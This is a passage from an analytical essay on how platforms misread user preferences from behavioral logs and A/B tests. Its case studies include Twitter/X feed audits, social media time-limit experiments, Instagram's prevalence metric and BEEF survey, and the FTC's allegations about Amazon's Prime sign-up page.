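Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, apply the same reasoning well beyond feeds. They distinguish predicting what people will do from inferring the mental state behind it, which they call inversion because it means working backwards from behavior to its cause. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can turn that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring mental states from behavioral data requires a similar theory, but people tend to overlook this because the meaning of a click seems more obvious than that of an echo.

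More data would help a platform predict that Ben will watch an eleventh video. But formal proofs show that the platform can't determine from behavior alone whether he wants to. It also needs assumptions about how people choose.

Kleinberg et al. support the argument with an audit of Facebook. The site's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers accounted for how interested the user was in the content. In a survey, the same users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no such pattern. A separate laboratory experiment suggested that people's choices become more biased when they have to hurry. Kleinberg et al. conclude that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions that users would not have endorsed. This is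 reasonable, but the feed and the friend suggestions differ in more than how much thought people give them.

Inferring what users want from their behavior can be useful even when it is imperfect. Search engineers once took clicks on the top result as a sign that it was the best one. A fairly small amount of eye-tracking research, which recorded where people looked on the page, helped show that people click high results partly because of their position. This changed how engineers interpreted an enormous number of clicks, and they corrected the rankings for the effect.

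Kleinberg et al. define a preference as what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately. They admit, in a note, that nobody can hope to measure people's true preferences. Researchers who want to test whether feeds go against users' wishes therefore need a proxy, and most have used survey answers.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The most direct test comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X), whose ranking algorithm predicted behavior such as replying to a tweet, sharing it or lingering on it. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed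 the two sets and asked each person the same questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it ("yes", "indifferent" or "no").

People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry people might have asked for an angry feed. Comparing the algorithm's choices with the newest tweets from the accounts they follow shows what the algorithm added to their choice.

Tweet authors expressed more anger in the tweets that the algorithm picked, by 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average timeline to about the 68th percentile. The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

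Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, people's behavior conflicted with what they said they wanted. Critics of engagement ranking don't always mention that the two roughly agreed for the rest of the feed.

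Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by survey answers. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted to see made the feed less partisan, but almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. The feed showed less hostility toward the reader's own side and about the same amount toward the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. People who say what they want to see may be asking for a more comfortable feed rather than a fairer one. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook study found the reverse, with stated preferences reducing the favoring of people's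 own race or religion. People may endorse political favoritism on reflection.

When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those without hostility toward the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more of their own side. But the ranking covered only twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could do with all its tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and some didn't finish. People could take part up to four times, and of the 2,504 times someone agreed to do so, 1,730 ended in usable answers, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the study.

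### A reply can be an argument

The audit compared feeds, so it couldn't show which behavior had misled the algorithm. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest one possibility in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They also used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 that they were opposite.

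Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The feed's promotion of those posts was slightly negatively correlated with people's values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fit a person's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People reply both to friends and to posts that infuriate them, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish between them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may prompt the algorithm to show them more like it.

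This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for its central step is thin. The researchers analyzed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 7% of these, or roughly 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

### Paying to be stopped

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that measured people's wish to use social media less through what they did. This largely avoids an objection that a defender of revealed preference could raise, which is that saying you want fewer angry tweets is easy, and people who mean it will stop reading them.

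The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) also describes the design and results. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app on each person's phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, chosen at random, could use the app to set themselves daily limits. A new limit took effect only the next day. When participants reached a limit, the app blocked further use, and in most cases they could not override the block immediately.

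Setting a time limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the people who could set one did. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and they were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. A person who wanted every minute they spent on Instagram would have no reason to pay for a limit on those minutes.

The phone log contained two conflicting choices by the same person, one made the day before and one made with the app open. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the earlier choice came from system 2, which plans ahead, and it gave the person a way to leave the app. Revealed preference can't determine which choice should count.

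In the other half of the experiment, the researchers spent three weeks paying randomly chosen people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit. The two-system model doesn't include habit, which could make matters worse for someone like Ben, since a feed that keeps him scrolling longer today would also raise his p tomorrow.

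Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use 31% less social media, about 48 minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. The estimated reduction was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% wanted no change in how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

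The 31% is a model's estimate for volunteers in the first year of the pandemic. The surveys also guided people in setting limits that matched their ideal amount of use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

The two-system model assumes that Ben's reflective side correctly forecasts how a visit will go, which is why he quits when the app stops being worth it. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, however, consistently underestimated their future use. A real Ben might therefore keep coming back well after he should have quit, and a platform that took his return visits as a sign of satisfaction would be wrong about him for even longer.

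### Do people feel better when they use it less?

People can want to use something less without being harmed by it. Kleinberg et al. cite an experiment by Allcott and colleagues among their evidence that people cut off from social media end up happier, but its results are weaker than that claim. Paying people to cut down raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The limits raised the index by 0.04, which could easily be chance. In two other experiments, Allcott and different co-authors had people deactivate their accounts for several weeks and found gains of 0.09 and about 0.05.

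Meta also ran a similar study, according to lawsuit filings reported by Reuters in November 2025. In 2020, it worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in the filings. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. The filings allege that the company attributed the findings to negative press coverage of Meta, while a staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

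Meta's objection deserves an answer, whatever its motives for making it. People know when they have left Facebook, so a study can't use the equivalent of a placebo pill. Those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and then report that they do. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because only the people who leave have that expectation. The same doubt applies to every deactivation study that relies on questionnaires, including the published ones.

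Expectation effects are less of a concern for Allcott and colleagues' main results, because expectations can influence what people say about their mood but can hardly account for a difference of 22 minutes a day in logged phone use. Their well-being results are also some evidence against a pure expectation effect. If people had only been repeating what they had read in the news, their reported mood would probably have improved at least as much as their concentration. Project Mercury is weak evidence because Reuters's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

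Meta could have let other researchers judge the study by publishing it, but company staff have argued against publishing internal research in general. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that a famous leak had shown him how such research ends up "misinterpreted and misrepresented". That can happen, but withholding a study also prevents anyone from finding out whether the company's interpretation was right.

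### Is it paternalistic to side with system 2?

Someone might accept this evidence and still ask why people's reflective preferences should take priority over what they choose in the moment. Ben chose to watch those six extra videos. If a platform hides them because he would disapprove of them tomorrow, it overrules his choice, and it is hard to see what entitles a company to do that.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones without arguing for that choice, and much depends on it. In the example, the six unwanted videos lower Ben's utility by 6 because the model leaves out any pleasure system 1 takes in them. If that pleasure counted, and came to 1 per video, it would offset the loss. Ben's net utility would be 8 rather than 2, and making the feed more moreish would not harm him.

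Sometimes what a person wants in the moment plainly should count, because their judgment on reflection is not reliably wiser. The father of three in Lukoff and colleagues' smartphone study played games on his phone to get away from a hectic house. If he later judged this a waste of time, he would be mistaken about what he needed. People's considered judgments can also be narrow, as the Twitter audit suggests.

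A platform has to rank posts somehow, and any ranking favors some of a person's wishes over others. Ranking by engagement favors the wishes behind a person's quickest reactions, and nobody asked users whether they wanted that.

A policy is paternalistic when it replaces the user's judgment with someone else's. Allcott and colleagues' limits were mostly not paternalistic, because people chose them, set the level themselves and would have paid to keep them. Those who were happy with their use could leave the feature alone. A platform that decided all of its users watched too much, and cut everyone's feed by 31%, would be imposing on the many people who had no such problem.

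Even a limit people choose for themselves can become a nuisance when circumstances change, for example if a friend in trouble messages them after the day's allowance has run out. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants limits that they could extend after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes. The idea is that the temptation to keep scrolling fades quickly, while a good reason to continue will still apply after the wait. Users still decide whether to extend the limit, but the extra time starts minutes later rather than immediately.

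This defense works only for people who have a settled view of how they want to spend their time and some awareness that they don't stick to it. Allcott and colleagues doubt that adolescents always have both. If a fifteen-year-old has never thought about how much Instagram is good for her, a limit can't serve her considered preference because she doesn't have one, and an adult who sets a limit is acting on their own idea of what is good for her.

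## Experiences and options that never reach the log

The father with diabetes relies on the recipe app every week, but the company has no record of him. The platform had a log of what Ana and Ben watched, and the difficulty was interpreting it. Other experiences leave no record. People may get what they came for without clicking, use a feature in a way the engineers didn't think to log, suffer harm without telling the company, or never be offered the option they would have chosen.

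### Searches that succeed without a click

Search engineers call a query abandoned when the user clicks on nothing, and they have generally treated abandonment as a bad sign. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page meets the searcher's need without a click or a second query. For example, someone who searches for a football score may be able to read it on the results page.

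One study examined abandoned queries from computers and phones in three countries. A significant portion looked like questions that a results page could have answered, and the share was higher on phones in every country. These figures show only how many people might have left satisfied. Someone who looks up tomorrow's weather and doesn't click has probably read the forecast, but may have been interrupted before reading it.

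A company that counts every abandoned query as a failure could reject changes that help users. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 queries end without a click, 200 because people gave up and 100 because they found the answer on the results page. The search engine then starts showing the weather above the results, and another 100 people no longer need to click. Abandonment rises from 30% to 40%, although no more people are giving up.

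The log records when people rephrase a query, as they did during the Bing bug. But people who instead close the browser or ask a colleague look the same in the log as those who were satisfied. The company could roughly estimate the size of each group by showing a one-question survey to a small sample of people who leave without clicking.

### Suggestions that people type out themselves

GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer can press a key to accept a suggestion. An obvious way to measure whether the suggestions help is to count how many programmers accept them.

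In *"It's Weird That it Knows What I Want"* (2023), Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched students in an introductory programming course use Copilot on a typical assignment, and interviewed them. Some students read a suggestion and then typed it out themselves instead of accepting it. These students used Copilot's code, but a count of accepted suggestions would group them with students who thought the suggestion was wrong.

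A student might do this to make sure she understands each line, or because she doesn't know about the shortcut. If she is trying to understand each line, an easier way to accept wouldn't help her. An observer sitting next to her can ask why she does it.

Once engineers know that students type out Copilot's suggestions by hand, they can write software that compares what a student types with what Copilot has just suggested. This would produce some false matches, because any programmer would write many short lines of code the same way, but it would log most of the use that is now missed. The engineers would have had little reason to build it if nobody had watched the students.

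### What Instagram's prevalence metric counts

It is much harder to log harm that one person does to another, because the same words can be a joke from a friend and a threat from a stranger. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has relied heavily on a metric called prevalence. As the Anchorage Daily News' *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram, employees raised safety concerns* explains, this is an estimate of the share of all views that go to content that breaks the company's rules:

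prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views

Meta published its first prevalence figures for bullying and harassment in November 2021. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) put the figure for Instagram at five to six views in every 10,000.

A low prevalence can still mean that many people encounter harassment, because the metric divides by views rather than by people. Suppose every user sees 2,000 items a week, and one of them is harassment. Prevalence is then 0.05%, and every user encounters harassment every week. If 1% of users see 100 such items each and everyone else sees none, prevalence is also 0.05%. Meta could use the figure to judge how well it keeps rule-breaking content out of view, but nobody can work out from it how many people have been harassed.

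The metric also leaves out content that the rules allow and, for bullying, some content that breaks them. Davis and Bhattacharyya state that the bullying figure covers only cases that Meta can judge without further information, such as a report from the person affected. It therefore excludes insults that are cruel only because of who sent them.

Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015, saw this happen to his daughter. When she was 16, she posted a video about cars on Instagram, and someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." Bejar wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the comment had deeply upset her but was far from breaking any rule. She could delete the comment or block the sender, who would still be free to do the same to other girls.

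Bejar had reason to think such cases were common. In his *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, he recalls that before 2015 his team at Facebook learned that well over 90% of the problems people reported didn't technically violate company policy. The team also learned that the content looked harmless to outsiders in half of the experiences teenagers marked as most intense. If this also holds for Instagram, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not address most of what upsets people.

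### The BEEF survey

Bejar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, he says that proposed goals based on the harm people experienced kept disappearing when senior executives reviewed them. He concluded that he would need data to persuade the company, because that was how it made decisions.

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a survey based on the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Internal slides from Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe its design and many of the results. The survey's 22 categories of bad experience came from interviews, earlier surveys, in-app reports, app-store reviews and other user input.

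Instagram asked a random sample of users about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random for each person. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never. If someone had experienced at least one of the five, the software picked one of those and asked where it had happened, how often, how the person felt and what they did about it. The researchers planned to combine the answers with logged data such as country, number of sessions and time spent.

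The sample also included a holdout group, users whom Instagram had kept on an older version to measure the effect of the well-being teams' recent work. The researchers wanted to be able to detect a one-percentage-point difference between this group and everyone else. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that difference for an issue that affects 10% of people requires 14,400 answers per group. Each person answered only five of the 22 questions, so collecting that many answers to every question takes about 63,000 people.

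The holdout comparison was disappointing for the well-being teams. People on the current version were less likely to have seen violent or disturbing images that bothered them and less likely to have had trouble posting, but they were more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The researchers listed no other statistically significant differences. Prevalence can't provide this kind of information, because a fall in views of rule-breaking content doesn't show whether users' experiences have improved.

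### How many people had bad experiences

Overall, 51.6% of respondents said that in the past week they had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. The full list of 22 issues includes seeing too many ads, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts, so 51.6% is not the share of users who suffer harm on Instagram, though people often quote it that way. The share who had experienced any of the 22 issues must be higher than 51.6%, because each respondent was asked about only five. The rates for particular issues are more informative.

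The overall rate was highest among people aged 16 and 17 (57.3%), followed by those aged 18 to 21 (55.7%) and 13 to 15 (54.1%). It was 31.2% among people aged 45 and over. The youngest group had the highest rate for eight of the 22 issues, more than any other age group.

Girls and boys tended to have different problems. At ages 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys. More boys than girls said they had been bullied. According to Bejar, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances.

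| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment, third quarter of 2021 | Views on Instagram | 0.05–0.06% |
| Target of bullying in the past week, ages 13–15 | People | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls |
| Unwanted sexual advances in the past week, ages 13–15 | People | 13% |

Meta's policy on bullying and harassment also covers repeated unwanted contact, so the first row can be compared with the other two. The figures in the table differ by a factor of more than 100. Bejar argued that such a gap showed Meta's definitions were flawed, but counting views instead of people could produce it even with perfect definitions. His evidence about complaints about things that broke no rule is more convincing.

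Bejar acknowledges that the researchers first put the rate of unwanted advances at 24.4% and later revised it to 13%. He also cites early figures for the same age group of 21.8% for bullying and 39.4% for feeling worse about oneself. Meta's slides show rates well below these for both boys and girls, so these early figures probably shouldn't be used either.

The order of the questions may have pushed the rates by age in the other direction. People who reported no bad experience were asked their age straight away, while those who reported one were asked follow-up questions first. About a third of respondents quit before the end, and the researchers had no age for them. If people with bad experiences were more likely to quit before giving their age, the rates for each age group would be too low.

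### What people did afterwards

Blocking or muting the other account was the most common response to a bad experience, and closing Instagram came second. The log records both actions but not the reasons for them. Bejar notes that people may block someone to get a day's break from an annoying friend or to keep a predator away. When a girl closes the app because a stranger has asked her for nude photos, the log records the end of a session, just as it does when she leaves for school.

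Engagement metrics would be particularly bad at detecting unwanted advances. When the researchers asked people whether an experience had stopped or discouraged them from posting, unwanted advances were among the issues with the least effect. A team that watched for a drop in posting might therefore notice people who couldn't log in long before it noticed the girls and boys who received unwanted advances. People reported that 68.6% of unwanted advances came through direct messages and 93.8% came from strangers.

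Few users reported their bad experiences to Meta. In his October 2021 email to the company's leaders, Bejar wrote that 51% of users had a bad experience every week, that 1% of those reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed. The 51% seems to come from the BEEF survey. If so, some of the gap is unsurprising, because a person whose app has crashed has no post to report. But a count of successful reports would still leave out nearly everything that people described in the survey.

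The low number of reports also depended on the form. Before 2015, Bejar's team at Facebook rewrote the questions that teenagers saw when they asked for help with bullying. The new version, in wording tested with teenagers, asked what was happening, what they felt and how strongly. Among 13- and 14-year-olds who started the questions, the share who finished rose from 11% to 82%, even though there were more steps. This was a comparison over time rather than an experiment, and the later version covered more kinds of problems. Still, the increase is large enough to suggest that a company may receive few complaints because complaining is difficult.

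### Meta's objections to the survey

*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that managers who had built their careers on lowering prevalence didn't welcome the BEEF survey. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "absurd" to suggest that the company had only begun such surveys in 2019 or that they conflicted with prevalence metrics, and said Meta acted on both.

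Stone is right about the dates. Bejar testified that he had built survey tools at Facebook before 2015, and BEEF took some of its questions from an existing Instagram survey about rule-breaking content. Stone also said that surveys had informed a tool that warns people before they post a comment that may be offensive. According to Davis and Bhattacharyya, people on Instagram edited or deleted their comment about half the time after such a warning. So Meta used what people told it, but that doesn't show whether it gave their answers enough weight compared with prevalence.

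In a March 2025 deposition, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" and said that Meta doesn't generally share their results, according to Rozen's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images*. The 19% figure comes from a 2021 survey of Instagram users that Mosseri was asked about in the deposition. About 8% of the 13- to 15-year-olds in that survey also said they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram.

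Mosseri has a point, because people misremember when things happened and interpret questions differently. Stone objected more specifically that the survey did not precisely define unwanted advances. One teenager might count a remark about her swimsuit as a sexual advance, and another might not. But only the person who receives a message can say whether it was unwanted, so self-reports are the best evidence available for that part of the question.

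The problem would not be small even if the survey were badly wrong. If nine out of ten of the young people who reported unwanted advances had misunderstood the question or got the week wrong, 1.3% of Instagram's users aged 13 to 15 would still be receiving them every week. These errors also matter less when researchers compare the holdout group with everyone else, because people in both groups should make them about equally often.

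Meta's alternative also depends partly on self-report. Davis and Bhattacharyya say that the company's bullying metrics reflect its need to rely on user reports. Those reports come only from people who found the form, thought one of its categories fitted and believed that sending it would help. A random survey can at least include people who would never have filled in the form.

### What the New Mexico court found

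The BEEF slides became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in December 2023. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. In August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. His ruling, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm and to make changes for users in New Mexico.

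The judge found that Meta's published prevalence reports were "insufficient" to inform the public of the risks to young users, partly because people would hardly ever come across them. To reach them in the app, a user had to open a menu, choose "help" and then find the community guidelines. The judge also faulted what the reports measured. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that they assess how well Meta complies with "its own ability to detect problems" and don't show how common those problems are.

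This supports Bejar's criticism of prevalence, but the court didn't endorse his solution. In his Senate testimony, Bejar had proposed that regulators require companies to survey teenagers regularly, ask whether they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days, and publish the results. The ruling doesn't require these surveys or mention BEEF by name. It does require Meta to show users a regular banner linking to safety information, including the Transparency Center, the part of Meta's website that hosts the prevalence reports.

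The judge also heard from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that Meta could design its recommendation algorithms differently and "ask users more often what they truly value". But the judge ordered no changes to the algorithms. He found the state's proposals vague and thought they would probably conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

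Prevalence remains Meta's headline measure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Instagram at 0.14–0.15%, up from 0.09–0.10% at the end of 2025, and attributes the rise to real-world events. Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in future reports. This may well make the estimates more accurate, but they will still leave out a comment like "Get back to the kitchen" if it breaks no rule.

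### A button that didn't exist

Part of the New Mexico order addresses missing data by requiring Meta to give users a clearly visible way to report unwanted sexual advances, in language that works for adolescents, and to respond promptly to those who report them. When Bejar prepared his testimony in September 2023, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag a conversation for this reason.

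Without such a button, the count of presses is zero, and an analyst could mistake that for an absence of complaints. The same goes for any choice a product doesn't offer. The recipe app has no button for printing the shopping list in large type, so no log will show that the woman wants one. An A/B test wouldn't reveal this either, because it compares only versions somebody has thought to build.

An interviewer can ask people what they wish they could do, and companies can then build it and see whether anyone uses it. This works for a feature like a print button, but some options people want depend on what everyone else does, so no company can offer them to one user at a time.

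### When people would rather that everyone left

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied an option of this kind in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to deactivate, including themselves. Real financial incentives gave participants a reason to answer truthfully.

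Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists would normally take these amounts as a measure of how much each product benefits its users. But the same users would have paid an average of $28 to have everybody, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everybody leave Instagram.

These answers are compatible because a student who quits TikTok alone is still surrounded by people who use it. Suppose four weeks are worth $0 to her if nobody around her uses the app. If everyone uses it, including her, she is $28 worse off than that. If everyone uses it except her, she loses another $59, for a total loss of $87. So she opens TikTok every day, although she would prefer that none of them had it.

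This differs from the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues found. A daily limit might help Ben, but it wouldn't help a student who has excellent self-control and has correctly worked out that she would be worse off leaving alone than staying. Her behavior reveals which of her two options she prefers, but revealed preference theory can't be used to infer how she ranks a third option that nobody gave her.

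The dollar amounts deserve some caution because the participants were students, who may mind being left out more than most people do, and they had to imagine a situation that none of them had experienced. Their answers may also depend on whether they expected everyone to move to another app. The averages hide considerable disagreement, since many users did want the platforms to exist. Even so, careless answering is unlikely to explain why people demanded money to leave alone but offered money to leave together.

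An ordinary A/B test would get this wrong. If a platform removed a feature for randomly chosen students while their friends kept it, those students would probably miss it, and the company would conclude that people value the feature. To find out whether students would be happier if nobody had it, the company would need to remove it for whole schools and compare them with schools that kept it. It would also have to ask the students how they felt, since one would expect use to fall whether they were relieved or not.

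## When A/B tests favor designs that users did not want

Companies sometimes keep a design because it wins A/B tests, even after learning from their users that the design works against them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused Amazon of doing this with Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery, video and music. Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year and had more than 200 million members in 2021, when Amazon last released a figure, according to OPB's *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025).

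Most of the detail comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), which quotes Amazon's internal documents to support the FTC's case against the company. Amazon denied wrongdoing, and the two sides settled before the jury reached a verdict.

### Joining Prime by mistake

In 2018, Amazon shoppers who weren't Prime members had to go through a page on the way to the checkout that had a large orange button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a small blue link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Pressing the button started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the order. When the trial ended, Amazon charged them for the membership unless they had cancelled. The price was in small print at the bottom of the page.

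Pressing that button counted as a sign-up. The FTC alleges that millions of people joined Prime without knowing it, some because they thought they were only choosing free delivery or continuing to checkout.

According to the complaint, a team at Amazon started collecting what it called customer frustrations in 2014. The researchers discovered the problem by analyzing the reasons people gave for cancelling, reading individual complaint tickets, and watching customers shop on Amazon during "shop-alongs", rather than by counting sign-ups. By 2018, Amazon knew fairly exactly what was wrong: the button didn't make clear that people were joining Prime, the option to decline was easy to miss, and customers didn't notice the price.

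Each of these methods has a weakness. Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, and one of the reasons they could give was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". This survey misses people who still don't know they are members and people who joined by accident but decided to stay. People who phoned to complain had a reason to exaggerate, because customer-service staff could give a larger refund to someone who said the sign-up was a mistake. A researcher on a shop-along can avoid both problems by watching a customer press the orange button and asking what she thinks she has just done, but a few dozen shoppers can't show how many millions are affected.

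In September 2020, Amazon estimated how many of its subscribers did not know they had subscribed. The public version of the complaint omits this estimate and most of Amazon's other figures.

### The wording Amazon tested

In 2018, an Amazon team tried out a clearer page on a small share of American shoppers.

| Part of the page | Existing version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Button that joins Prime | "Get FREE two-day shipping" | "Start your 30-day FREE trial" |
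| Link that declines | "Continue without fast, free shipping" | "No Thanks" |
| Price and automatic renewal | In the fine print | Also outside the fine print |

Subscription numbers suffered, and the FTC alleges that the Prime division ended the project for that reason.

The complaint states that Amazon experimented with clearer designs in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and that its leaders had the changes undone each time. But its detailed account describes only one test, in 2018, and one launch, in 2020. For 2019 it describes only a meeting, at which a senior vice president allegedly vetoed anything that would reduce enrollment and told the Prime team to improve the page "while not hurting signups".

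In the 2020 launch, Amazon turned the link for declining into a "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and put "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the button for joining. Subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. In December, executives decided to return to the old page permanently.

In 2021, a memo again advised against a clearer sign-up page because of the "shock to business performance". But the FTC began investigating that March, and in May Amazon decided to make changes. Yuan (2025) reports in *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says* that a former employee at the trial also attributed the changes to the FTC's scrutiny.

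### What a fall in sign-ups can mean

A count of sign-ups includes people who wanted to join and people who joined by mistake, so

change in sign-ups = change in willing members + change in mistaken members

An A/B test measures only the left side. Suppose Amazon shows each version of the page to 100,000 shoppers. The existing page produces 5,000 sign-ups and the clearer one 4,200. The table shows two of the many ways this could have happened.

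| | Existing page | Clearer page, if it mostly prevents mistakes | Clearer page, if it mostly puts people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 5,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Joined by mistake | 1,000 | 210 | 840 |
| Wanted to join | 4,000 | 3,990 | 3,360 |

In the first case, the new page prevents 790 mistakes and loses ten willing members, so almost any customer would call it an improvement. In the second, it prevents only 160 mistakes and loses 640 willing members, which could happen if "Start your 30-day FREE trial" sounds like more trouble than free shipping. The A/B test measures the same 16% fall in sign-ups in both cases, however many shoppers take part.

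Amazon could tell the two cases apart by asking 500 new members from each group whether they had meant to join. About 20% of those who saw the existing page would say no. Among those who saw the clearer page, 5% would say no in the first case and 20% in the second. With samples of this size, Amazon could estimate, to within roughly 200, how many willing members it had lost, which is enough to distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 640.

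More telemetry would only partly help distinguish people who joined Prime by mistake from those who wanted it. A member who never uses Prime may well have joined by mistake, but someone who joined by mistake and later orders something may get free delivery and look like a satisfied user. The FTC also alleges that Amazon encouraged people who had joined unknowingly to start using the benefits, which would make the two groups even harder to tell apart.

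Renewals are even weaker evidence. According to the complaint, when designers asked the executive in charge of Prime about these practices, he answered that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great program it was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with the situation. Some of them surely did come to like Prime, but the membership renews unless the member cancels it. People who don't know they have subscribed won't cancel, and because they haven't chosen to renew, their renewals can't be used to infer what they prefer.

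An internal document from 2020 identified another difficulty with Amazon's experiments, which used the existing page as their baseline. If the company had started with the clear page and somebody had proposed the confusing one, the same test would have shown sign-ups rising by 19%, and a careful manager might have asked why a few words on a button were so persuasive. Because the confusing page was already in place, the same difference looked like a loss, and the designers who wanted to remove that page had to justify losing sign-ups.

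### Leaving Prime

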